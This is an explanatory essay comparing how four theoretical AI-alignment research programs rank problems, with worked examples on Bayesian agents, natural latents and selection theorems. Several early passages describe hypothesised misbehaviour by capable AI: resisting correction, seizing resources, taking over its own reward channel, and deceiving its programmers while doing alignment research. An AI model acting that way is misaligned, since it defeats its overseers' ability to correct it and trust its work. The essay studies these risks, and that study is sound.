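# How four theoretical programs rank the problems of AI alignment

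## What a problem ordering is, and where the four programs come from

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want from them. This is hardest when the systems are more capable than their supervisors, who can then no longer catch every mistake by looking. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if the system reliably pursues beneficial goals. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so Soares and Fallenstein worried that a capable system with a carelessly chosen goal would have a reason to take resources that people are using, and to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

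### Two ways to fail, and the case for theory

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals by hand. They choose a training objective, a score that an automatic procedure improves by adjusting the system, and use the system that results. The objective itself may be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein retell a case that Bird and Layzell described in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and mutates candidate designs) was used to design an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which produced an oscillating output by amplifying signals from nearby computers.

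A good objective is not enough either, because the trained system may pursue something else. Suppose a company trains a robot to carry rubbish to the bin, in offices where every bin is red. "Go to the bin" and "go to the red thing" earn the same score, so the developers find out which one the robot learned only when it enters a building with a red fire extinguisher. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute make the general point in *Learning Theory* that a model can do well on its loss, the error score that training lowers, and still act unsafely in a different setting. Alignment researchers often call the problem of choosing the objective outer alignment, and the problem of getting the trained system to match it inner alignment. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, combined the choice of objective with a second requirement, that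 a system avoid undesirable behaviour even where its objective does not quite fit what its designers meant.

Soares and Fallenstein thought the usual way of making a machine safe, which is to build it, test it and fix what breaks, would be insufficient for systems smarter than their testers. Such systems could find plans that no test had covered and do catastrophic damage with them. Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system has to solve, and exactly why that particular system will solve it. Only the second of these has to wait until the system exists, so they saw work for theorists in 2014, before there were any large language models to test.

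They use chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves by backtracking. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut for choosing moves is a good one. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence.

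Vanessa Kosoy, whose own program is discussed below, also argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that experiments alone leave people unsure how a result carries over to new scales and architectures. She says a proof that a design is aligned would narrow the question to whether the proof's assumptions hold. She compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is a birthday. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory, uses the example of steam engines, which engineers needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters.

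None of this proves that theory has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein grant that application has often preceded theory, and they base their argument on the harm that mistakes can do in safety-critical work. The steam engine is also a slightly awkward example for a theorist, because engineers ran engines for more than a century before thermodynamics existed, and much of thermodynamics came from studying those engines. So one can accept the need for a theory and still think that it should come from studying existing machines.

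### The ideal Bayesian agent

Much of this theory starts from an idealized picture of a mind that learns and acts. The agent holds several hypotheses about the world and gives each a probability before it has seen anything; these starting probabilities are its prior. When evidence e arrives, it revises the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The agent shifts probability from hypotheses that made the evidence unlikely to those that made it likely. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability.

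An agent thinks a coin is fair with probability 0.9 and two-headed with probability 0.1. Someone offers it a bet that costs 0.70 and pays 1 if the next toss is heads. Heads has probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, so the agent declines. It then watches three tosses, all heads. A fair coin does that one time in eight and a two-headed coin always does, so the probability that the coin is fair falls to about 0.53 and the probability that it is two-headed rises to about 0.47. Heads now has a probability of about 0.74, and the agent takes the bet.

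The example is simplified because the agent was given its two hypotheses. An agent in the real world needs a prior over everything that might be going on. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a hypothesis about where the observations come from, and giving a program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L). Each additional bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. Researchers call this the Solomonoff prior, and it expresses Occam's razor as a formula.

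Solomonoff's agent only predicts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, also acts. In each turn AIXI emits an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward. A policy π is a complete rule for choosing actions given what has happened so far, and AIXI follows the policy that maximizes

Σ 2^(−L(q)) × V(π, q)

where q runs over all programs that could be the environment, L(q) is the length of q, and V(π, q) is the total reward that π would earn if q were the true environment. Shane Legg and Hutter later used essentially this sum as a measure of intelligence for any policy whatever. AIXI scores highest on it by construction.

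AIXI is a definition, not a design. It is uncomputable because its sum includes programs that never halt, and no general procedure can identify all of them. It is also separate from its world and exchanges signals with it, whereas a real AI runs on hardware that is part of the world and that the AI might alter. Finally, AIXI receives its reward through its own observations. Soares and Fallenstein expected agents that score well on Legg and Hutter's measure to seize control of the observation channel rather than bring about what the reward was supposed to represent. People's goals concern things in the world, such as money, diamonds or other people's flourishing, rather than patterns of camera pixels.

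Researchers already disagree about how to respond to these defects. Kosoy treats them as problems to fix, and frames the whole foundational part of her program as repairing AIXI and the understanding of agents like it. John Wentworth, interviewed on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*), called the ideal agent a limiting case that real agents approach, with humans closer to it than bacteria and bacteria closer than rocks. He treats a mismatch between real agents and the mathematics as evidence against the mathematics.

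### Reading an ordering off a program

A problem ordering is a research program's view of which problems must be solved first, which follow from them and which can be left aside. Two programs may agree on what the problems are and still order them in opposite ways. For example, two groups might both list "say mathematically what an agent is" and "explain what deep learning learns". One might start with agents because without a definition nobody knows what to look for inside a network, while the other starts with deep learning because a theory of agents built in advance may not describe any system that people train.

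Something close to this has happened. Kosoy lists both problems, with the foundational theory of agents at the top and deep learning theory well down. Timaeus, a research organization that works on singular learning theory, chose the reverse order. In *Announcing Timaeus*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) focused the organization on studying how networks learn and left a broader agenda for later.

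Kosoy ranks deep learning theory low because mainstream academia already gives it plenty of attention and because a breakthrough might make AI more capable. She still thinks it could help, since she finds it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn with roughly the kind of prior she is searching for, in which case a theory of them would be another route to it. Timaeus also takes the capabilities risk seriously, but went ahead while seeking advice on how to handle it. A low rank can therefore mean that a problem doesn't matter, that someone else is working on it, or that working on it is dangerous, and only the first of these is a claim about which problem depends on which.

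Working out an ordering therefore takes some inference. The obvious evidence is researchers' stated priorities, but these often mix importance with convenience. Soares and Fallenstein are unusually open about this. They chose problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and unsafe to hand over to machines. They called program verification (proving that code meets its specification) absolutely crucial, but left it out because a lively community was already working on it.

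Better evidence comes from researchers' arguments that one problem cannot be solved, or cannot be solved safely, before another. Anyone who disagrees with such an argument can say which step fails. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, argue that an AI system could do useful research on computer vision even if its own vision were poor at first, but that it could not safely research how to make AI systems tolerate their programmers' errors. A system with a motive to deceive its programmers would have the same motive while doing that research. Researchers therefore have to solve error tolerance before they delegate alignment research to machines.

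A prerequisite problem, in the strict sense, is one that the later steps cannot do without. Enthusiasm for an approach is easy to mistake for an argument that it is a prerequisite. For example, Wentworth (2021) wrote in *Selection Theorems* that good enough theorems "would get us most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment". He was claiming that they would nearly suffice, not that no other route exists.

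The third kind of evidence is effort, meaning what people write about, hire for and spend money on. It can reveal a priority that nobody has stated, but it also depends on skill and opportunity. Soares and Fallenstein called learning what to value a vital problem but gave it only one of their six topics. They gave four to the design of reliable agents, which offered the most questions they could work on at the time. Timaeus started with a $142,000 grant and an agenda from a specialist in algebraic geometry, so it was unlikely to begin with decision theory. Where the three kinds of evidence conflict, the claimed dependencies deserve the most weight, because only they give a reason that would also apply to people with other skills and funders.

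### The four programs

Natural abstractions is Wentworth's program, which he was presenting as an independent researcher by May 2022. Its central hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same high-level concepts. Its main mathematical object is the natural latent, a hidden variable meant to carry over from one mind's model to another's.

The selection theorems program is also Wentworth's, and he announced it in September 2021. Its aim is to prove which internal structures will be favoured by evolution, training or market competition, and so to learn what goals and world models look like in the systems they produce.

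The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's program for developing a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She first described the program in 2018 and restated it in April 2023. Its best-known part is infra-Bayesianism, a way for agents to reason when none of their hypotheses fully describes the real world.

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, established the agenda that applies it to alignment, and Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus in October 2023 to pursue that agenda. The agenda's premise is that training data determine the geometry of the loss, which Hoogland and Murfet discuss in The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. One of its main tools is the local learning coefficient, which measures the effective complexity of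 a network's solution.

Three of the four programs grew out of MIRI's agent-foundations work or in response to it. Kosoy's is the closest to that work. She starts from AIXI, as Soares and Fallenstein did, and shares many of their criticisms of it. MIRI has also supported her research, as Petillo notes in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*. Wentworth kept MIRI's question but changed the method. According to *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?*, a short explainer, MIRI's researchers list the properties they want and then search for mathematics that has them, while he starts with structures that already exist, such as markets and the bacterium E. coli. LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, tags both Kosoy's 2023 overview and the recent work on natural latents *Agent Foundations*.

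Singular learning theory has different origins, in Watanabe's statistics and Murfet's geometry. Its researchers held their first conference on alignment in Berkeley in summer 2023. By late 2024, a conference called ILIAD had brought them together with people from agent foundations, as Hoogland recounts in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024).

This history affects how much weight to give agreement among the programs. Natural abstractions and selection theorems are both Wentworth's, and he means them to fit together. Abstractions describe the world, selection theorems describe the insides of systems under selection pressure, and he hopes to show that selection makes the insides mirror the world. When both programs put the same problem first, that is closer to one opinion than to two. The other programs are not isolated either. Kosoy thanks both Wentworth and Gietelink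 Oldenziel for reviewing a draft of her 2023 overview, so where the three still rank the problems differently, it is probably not because they are unaware of each other's views.

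## Natural abstractions: first learn how concepts carry over between minds

People cared about friends, trees and the theatre long before anyone knew that friends and trees consist of quantum fields. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth concludes that human values take their inputs from the concepts in people's own models of the world, not from the world's microscopic state. An AI meant to protect trees therefore needs a concept of a tree that matches the human one, and its goal has to be defined in terms of that concept. Alignment researchers call the challenge of achieving this the pointers problem.

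Suppose engineers find a pattern of activity in a trained network that rises whenever the network sees an aerial photograph of a forest. The pattern might represent forests, or it might represent any green land, including golf courses. The available examples may not be enough to determine which. Wentworth thinks engineers can't settle on an alignment target, meaning what the AI should want or do, until they know what kind of thing a concept is and whether the AI has the same concepts they do.

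Wentworth argues for this order in *The Plan* (2023), part of a yearly series on his strategy. He doesn't claim to know which route to alignment will work, so he looks for "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that turn up on many routes and so probably also on routes nobody has thought of. Understanding abstraction is his main candidate. On the interpretability route, researchers try to read a network's internals, and they often decide in advance that some unit, such as a single neuron, stands for one concept. The units turn out to respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes that as a sign that the researchers picked the wrong units, and he wants a theory of how to find the right ones. On the agent-theory route, someone might want a formula that finds anything in a physics simulation that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does. The copies are never identical atom for atom, and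 Wentworth thinks about 80% of the problem is defining what makes one thing a copy of another.

Both examples show that questions about abstraction come up early. They don't quite show that a general theory has to come first, since a microbiologist can recognise a dividing bacterium without one. Wentworth answers that a definition has to hold up under strong pressure to score well on it. He recalls the Soviet factory that made useless thumbtacks when its target was the number of nails, then useless lumps of metal when its target was weight. Small errors are tolerable, because if a measure is never more than ε away from what people want, the option that scores highest on it is at most 2ε worse than the best option. The nail targets failed because, in the conditions the factory created, they had stopped tracking usefulness at all. A definition of "tree" that works most of the time could fail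 in the same way.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is Wentworth's reason for thinking that concepts can carry over between minds. It combines three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

One claim is that the world abstracts well, meaning that short summaries of complicated systems can keep nearly everything that matters for predicting what happens elsewhere. Wentworth (2025), in the latest edition of *The Plan*, illustrates this with a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies an observer's uncertainty about their speeds. Soon, of everything the observer knew at the start, only a few quantities that the collisions leave unchanged are still useful, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box.

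Another claim is that many kinds of mind converge on the same summaries. The gas example supports this too, because the limit on prediction comes from the gas and applies to any observer. Soares, who had independently hoped for a theory like this, described a gap between superintelligence and omniscience. A mind with near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, and enough computing power to simulate every collision, could predict the speed of a particular molecule. Any lesser mind, however clever, can use only the gas's energy. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also point to signs that separately trained neural networks develop similar representations. They add that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so babies must rule out most possible meanings before they hear the word.

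The remaining claim is that minds converge on human concepts, including the ones people's values are about. The example of a gas provides little evidence for that. A reader commenting on the 2025 plan objected that love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less natural for AIs. This may be too pessimistic about an AI trained on human writing, because that training favours learning what people mean by love, whatever the AI's architecture. The same reader's second objection is harder to answer. How people revise their values as they learn and reflect also seems to depend on how their minds work, so an AI could share every concept people have today and still not revise its values as they would.

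### What a natural latent is

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call a latent variable Λ a natural latent over two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that an observer who knows Λ can't improve a prediction of X₂ by looking at X₁:

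P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Because of mediation, Λ leaves out nothing that connects the two parts. Because of redundancy, it contains nothing peculiar to one of them.

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 flips, X₂ is the last 500, and Λ is the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, which is 0.7. An observer who doesn't know the bias and sees 350 heads in the first half will expect about 350 in the second. An observer who already knows the bias will expect 350 in the second half even after an unusual 370 in the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

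It satisfies redundancy only roughly. In n flips of a coin with bias p, the share of heads typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For each half, that is √(0.21/500), or about 0.02, so the two halves give nearly the same estimate of the bias, such as 0.71 and 0.69.

The complete list of the first 500 results also satisfies mediation, since an observer who has the list gains nothing by looking at the first half again. But it fails redundancy badly, because nobody could reconstruct the list from the other 500 results. Treating the flips as 1,000 separate observables gives a much worse result than treating them as two batches, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for 1,000 rolls of a die, partly because their bound on the error grows with the number of observables.

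### The translation theorem

Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, but they may explain these observations with quite different latent variables. Alice might think of a biased coin while Bob uses a large neural network. Wentworth and Lorell assume nothing about Bob's latent except that it mediates between X₁ and X₂. They prove that Alice, whose own latent also mediates, can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

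The proof that a natural latent is enough starts from redundancy, which lets us write Alice's latent as f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, so if they varied, learning one would reveal the other and they would not be independent. They must therefore be constant. Each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Alice's, so hers is a function of his.

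A weaker condition would not be enough, because Bob's latent could be as crude as a full copy of X₁. That copy mediates for the same reason the list of 500 results did, so Alice's guarantee covers it only if X₁ alone determines her latent. Bob could instead store a copy of X₂, so X₂ alone must determine her latent too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different labels. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to interpretability. Suppose a network has learned to predict rolls of a biased die, and a researcher finds activations that mediate between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred. Those activations must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with much else. If she can also estimate them from either set of rolls alone, they encode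 the bias and essentially nothing more.

The Bob who stores raw data also shows that the guarantee may be of little practical use. The coin's bias is roughly a function of his list of flips, but only because someone could count the heads. The theorem doesn't specify where in a network to look for a concept, or how much work it would take to extract it. Wentworth and Lorell do expect trained systems to represent concepts more directly than this Bob does. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a mind that can pass only limited information between its parts has a reason to use it. They offer this as an intuition, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

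### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact natural latents are rare. For example, two switches that agree nine times out of ten have no exact natural latent. A constant satisfies redundancy but explains none of the connection between them. A copy of one switch explains all of it, but nobody can recover that copy with certainty from the other switch.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version with errors, which they measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mediation error, ε_med, measures how far the true probabilities are from ones that satisfy mediation exactly. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about the latent that can remain after someone has seen only one of the two parts. If Bob's latent mediates to within ε_med and Alice's is redundant to within ε_red, then the uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's is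 at most

ε_med + 2 × ε_red

So small violations of the conditions cause only small errors in translation. In the worked example, a coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000, and all biases are equally likely at the start. Alice's latent is whether most flips in a batch came up heads, and Bob's is the coin's bias. The two batches are likely to have different majorities only if the coin is nearly fair, so the redundancy error is small, averaging 0.058 bits. Bob's latent mediates exactly, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. With batches of 500, the redundancy error is about 0.08 bits and the bound is about 0.16 bits.

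### The bounty

Wentworth and Lorell used the majority for this calculation instead of the bias because an exact bias has endless decimal places, so no finite number of flips can determine it. Their earlier work used a weaker form of redundancy, under which an observer who has seen one part learns nothing more about Λ from the other. Λ may then contain some randomness that neither part reveals. They call a latent that meets the weaker condition stochastic and one that meets the strict condition deterministic.

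In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors larger by at most a modest factor. Stochastic latents are relatively easy to test for in data, so a proof would let researchers search for those and then convert them to deterministic ones. In August 2025 they closed the bounty with their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They thought their proof limited the increase in error to a factor of 9.

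The proof was wrong. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) report that they found a faulty step that could introduce an error of any size. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the proof. The flaw doesn't affect the translation theorem, which has a separate proof that doesn't use this step. Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true, because in their numerical searches over small cases the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

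In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, which he had produced with language models over about a month and checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. It established a factor of 1,771, and other contributors have since reported lowering it to 96. The proof settles that a finite factor exists, but a smaller factor would make the result more useful. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent whose errors add up to 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic one with errors of up to 0.96 bits, nearly the uncertainty of a coin toss. If the true factor is about 2, as the numerical evidence suggests, the same latent would guarantee one with errors of about 0.02 bits. Lorell also wants a simpler proof, since people can learn little from the present one.

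### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a theory of concepts published in 2025, is a rival to natural latents. Abram Demski, who reviewed it in a post also titled *Condensation*, finds its goals and methods similar to Wentworth's. Eisenstat wants to store information so that typical questions need only a small part of it. Claude Shannon's information theory deals with how to encode information when all of it has to be encoded, and good compression mixes everything together. If the information were stored in books on a shelf, the amount a question needs would be the total length of the books someone has to take down to answer it.

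Suppose that some questions about the 1,000 coin flips concern the first half, some the second, and some both. If all the flips are compressed into one book, a reader has to open the whole book even for a question about one half. If each half has its own book, a reader with a question about both has to read the information they share twice. A more efficient arrangement has a short book for the shared information, which is roughly the coin's bias, and a separate book for what is left of each half. Searching for an efficient arrangement therefore isolates the bias without having to state mediation and redundancy as conditions.

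Condensation also arranges many latents over many variables at once, whereas the basic natural latent conditions apply to one latent at a time. It could therefore better suit ordinary concepts, which overlap and build on each other. Wentworth aims to handle such concepts too, by combining natural latents into larger structures. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* he expects that concepts such as cars, rolling and orangeness will need several latents, with different conditions on each.

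### The 2023 critiques and Wentworth's replies

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the program in 2023, after checking their understanding with Wentworth in person. They wrote out formal proofs of some results he had only sketched, and criticised the program. Soares published a shorter, harsher review the same year. He shared the hope behind the program, but found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

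Both reviews objected that Wentworth's main theorems concerned infinitely many variables. Soares used windows as an example. Someone who forgot everything about one window could guess much of its width and tint from other windows, so these properties look like part of a natural abstraction. But there are only finitely many windows, and Soares could not get a theorem from Wentworth that applied to them. Wentworth confirmed that the theorem needed an infinite set. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that finite approximations were clearly the right approach, and that he had kept his proofs informal because he didn't yet know how to handle them.

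The 2025 theorem needs only two observables and has explicit error bounds, which largely answers this objection. Soares also worried that defining "window" by what one can infer from other windows may be circular, because one must already know which things are windows. The theorem doesn't resolve this, since it takes X₁ and X₂ as given. Wentworth says that natural latent conditions can also pick out some clusters of similar things, which would help. The reader who raised love and humour thinks the problem goes deeper, and that Wentworth generalised too fast from a few examples and lumped together a particular tree and the category "tree".

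Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one division because causes act locally, and that nobody would use a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space. One of the reviewers answered that physicists describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is not a local description. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agents can agree on a division, so this disagreement is still open.

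The reviewers also complained that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced the project, although he regards the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether different networks learn the same things. Wentworth said that he runs experiments when they help him find the right answer, and that he had done some simple ones on small image networks. He was also sceptical that interpretability could make much progress by working out a network's circuits and relying on people's understanding of its inputs. He argued that a neural network already is a circuit and people already understand its inputs, so if those were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He thinks the method has worked mainly on small, simple circuits, such as edge detectors in image networks, and that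 it fails in later layers. This is a good argument against relying on that method, but it doesn't show that a theory of abstraction is the only alternative.

The reviewers' most important doubt was about the ordering. They found it plausible that agent foundations needs a theory of abstraction, but they weren't sure that such a theory was necessary or even a good first step. Wentworth replied that this shouldn't be clear to outsiders yet, and that people need to spend a long time failing at the problems of agent foundations before they see why abstraction keeps coming up. He may well have reached his view that way, but his reply gives people without that experience no reasoning to check, and the ordering depends on this claim more than on any theorem.

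### The order of work in *The Plan*

The 2025 plan keeps the order of the 2023 version. Researchers first clear up enough of their confusion about agency and abstraction for interpretability to work and keep working in new situations. They then look for a good alignment target among an AI's internal concepts and redirect the AI's search process towards it. Wentworth calls this a median plan among many possible ones, and he puts most of his effort into abstraction because he thinks most of the other plans get stuck there too.

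Natural latents were Wentworth's main focus in 2023 and 2024. He now calls them a foothold and is looking for the next one in two directions. The direction he calls territory-first studies physical systems, as in the gas example, to find which summaries suit them. He lists several gaps here. Natural latents specify which information has to pass between parts of a system, but much less about how a mind should represent it. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this in 2023, and Wentworth agreed. Natural latents might also identify voltage and current as the right variables for describing a circuit without giving the law that connects them. He also wants to know why technical diagrams in so many fields consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether that format can express every natural abstraction.

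In the mind-first direction, researchers would train several kinds of network on data from the physical world and look for what their representations of it have in common. They would hope to learn how networks store structure in general, and then use this to identify which structures the world contains. Wentworth understands this direction less well than the other. He thinks it probably requires singular learning theory or something like it, although that theory doesn't answer the central question of how a network represents its environment.

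He expects progress in either direction to make the other much easier, so the plan doesn't rank them. If advanced AI arrives soon, he would hand some of the work to AI systems. But he thinks human understanding would still limit how fast the work goes, because people would need it to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. He therefore intends to keep working on the foundations until very late.

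## Selection theorems: first learn what training and evolution select for

Wentworth's work on natural latents is about the things that goals refer to, such as trees. It doesn't explain what a goal is or what form it takes inside a system. Theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth doubts that this format fits real agents, and he points out that theorists disagree about the function's inputs. Some assign utilities to the outcomes of bets and others to states of the whole world, while human goals seem to concern variables in people's own models of the world.

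Wentworth wants to settle the matter by proving which designs survive evolution, training or market competition. The search for a proof can start from an everyday observation. For example, organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and he suggests looking for a general theorem that explains why.

### The type signature of an agent

Wentworth borrows a term from programming and asks for an agent's type signature. A function's type signature states what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same signature because both turn a number into a number.

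*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an explainer written for a contest, applies the idea to two floor-cleaning robots. Robot A prefers a polished floor when the floor is bare and a bare floor when it is polished, so it applies and strips polish forever. Robot B polishes the floor and moves on to the next room. In a comment correcting a detail of the explainer, Wentworth suggests that B's goal assigns each state of the room a number, which B tries to increase, while A's may assign each state a preferred next state. Preferred next states can form a cycle, but B can't return to an earlier state while its number keeps increasing. Robot A also stores the world as its current camera image, so holding a photograph of another room in front of the lens can make it act as if it were in that room.

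A full answer, for Wentworth, has three parts. Representation covers the agent's components and the data structures that describe them. Interfaces are what those components pass to each other and exchange with the environment. Embedding is how all this corresponds to the neurons or transistors that the agent consists of. For the overall shape he starts from a formula by Scott Garrabrant, which he discusses in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021):

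(A → B) → A

Here A stands for actions and B for outcomes. The part in brackets is a model that predicts an outcome for each action, and the agent takes this model and returns an action. Nothing in low-level physics is labelled a "model", so Wentworth also wants a theorem about when part of the physical world can be summarised in this way.

### Why Wentworth asks this before choosing a target

In the comments on *Selection Theorems*, Rohin Shah asked how such theorems could take researchers most of the way to alignment. Wentworth replied that the main obstacle to outer alignment is that people don't know what kind of thing human values are, and so don't know what to align an AI with. He said the main obstacle to inner alignment is similar, because people searching a trained network for unwanted goals don't know what kind of thing to look for. He expected selection theorems to help with both,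 and thought their use for understanding human values would probably matter most.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that people need to discover the right format. He expected them to choose one because it was useful, for example for comparing how two models rate the same future. Wentworth replied that a system won't necessarily fit the format people would like. Suppose a model predicts that a parcel will arrive at either 9:00 or 17:00. Someone who insists on a single average gets 13:00, when the parcel will almost certainly not arrive. Wentworth is right that a convenient format can mislead, but this doesn't show that a theorem has to come first, because anyone who looks at the whole prediction can see both likely times.

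### Coherence theorems as selection arguments

Robot A wastes polish, and a trader with circular preferences wastes money in the same way. He might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the apple. He then has his original apple and three pence less. Inconsistent probabilities also lose money. A trader who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60 pence for one worth £1 if it doesn't. He spends £1.20 and always gets £1 back.

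Both traders follow dominated strategies, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Coherence theorems show, under various assumptions, that any strategy that isn't dominated is equivalent to maximising expected utility. *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, a companion to Wentworth's original post, predicts from this that better strategies should outcompete dominated ones if the selection process can find them. What remains should behave at least approximately like an expected-utility maximiser.

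This inference has several weaknesses. Circular preferences don't harm an animal if nobody ever offers it the series of swaps. The theorems also need a resource that works like money. Shah argues that coherence implies goal-directed behaviour only with an added assumption, such as a resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. *Understanding Selection Theorems* objects that the notion of a resource should be derived in the proof rather than assumed, since even reproductive fitness is a label biologists apply to organisms, not a basic physical quantity.

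Another weakness is that many coherence theorems ignore an agent's internal state. Suppose two flatmates will move only if neither ends up worse off. One wants more space and the other wants a shorter commute. They would refuse to swap a small central flat for a large distant one, or the reverse, even with a small discount. You can't explain these choices by giving each flat a single number, yet nobody can exploit the choices to drain the flatmates' savings. Wentworth found a similar problem in financial markets, which are hard to exploit but don't generally behave like a single expected-utility maximiser. He proposes that such systems are best represented as a committee of utility functions. He has proved this only for the version without probabilities.

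The flatmates violate completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims more broadly that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. A commenter called the essay's title plainly wrong and wanted a stronger argument against completeness. But anyone who claims that selection would eliminate agents with incomplete preferences has to show it, and a theorem that assumes completeness can't do that.

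Even where the inference works, it only describes behaviour. An observer can work out probabilities and utilities from the agent's choices, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent contains a utility function, because the agent might be a long list of situations and responses.

The Kelly criterion, a rule for gambling and investing, is unusual among these results because it is directly about which agents survive. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and traders can bet on it at even odds. Betting everything on heads each time gives the highest expected wealth, but one tail ruins the trader, and only about 0.6% of such traders survive ten tosses. A trader who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth bets 20% of their wealth on heads each time, and that wealth typically grows by about 2% per toss. Over a long series of independent bets, that trader almost certainly has the highest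 growth rate. This result predicts which traders will be left in the market but, as *Some Existing Selection Theorems* notes, gives no philosophical reason to want logarithmic wealth.

### The gooder regulator theorem

Results about world models start from a much older claim about regulators, which are things that control a system, as a thermostat controls a room. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it controls, meaning the two have matching structures.

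In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls this claim false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. The theorem implies only that the regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state. A thermostat that always gives the same heater setting for the same outdoor temperature would meet this condition. A comment on his post quotes the mathematician John Baez, who gave up on the original paper's notation and derived his own version of what he thought the theorem should be. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that nothing about a regulator's internal structure can be inferred from the original result or the first repair in Wentworth's post alone.

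Wentworth's second repair is the gooder regulator theorem, which adds a delay. Suppose a ship's navigator reads the instruments in the morning, writes the captain a note and goes to bed. In the evening orders arrive, and the captain has to choose a course using only the note and the orders. The readings are X, the true state of the sea is S, the note is M and the orders are Y. Selection favours good voyages and, among notes that work equally well, those that carry the least information. If the possible orders are varied enough, the theorem shows that the best note is equivalent to

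P(S | X)

which is the probability of each state of the sea given the morning's readings.

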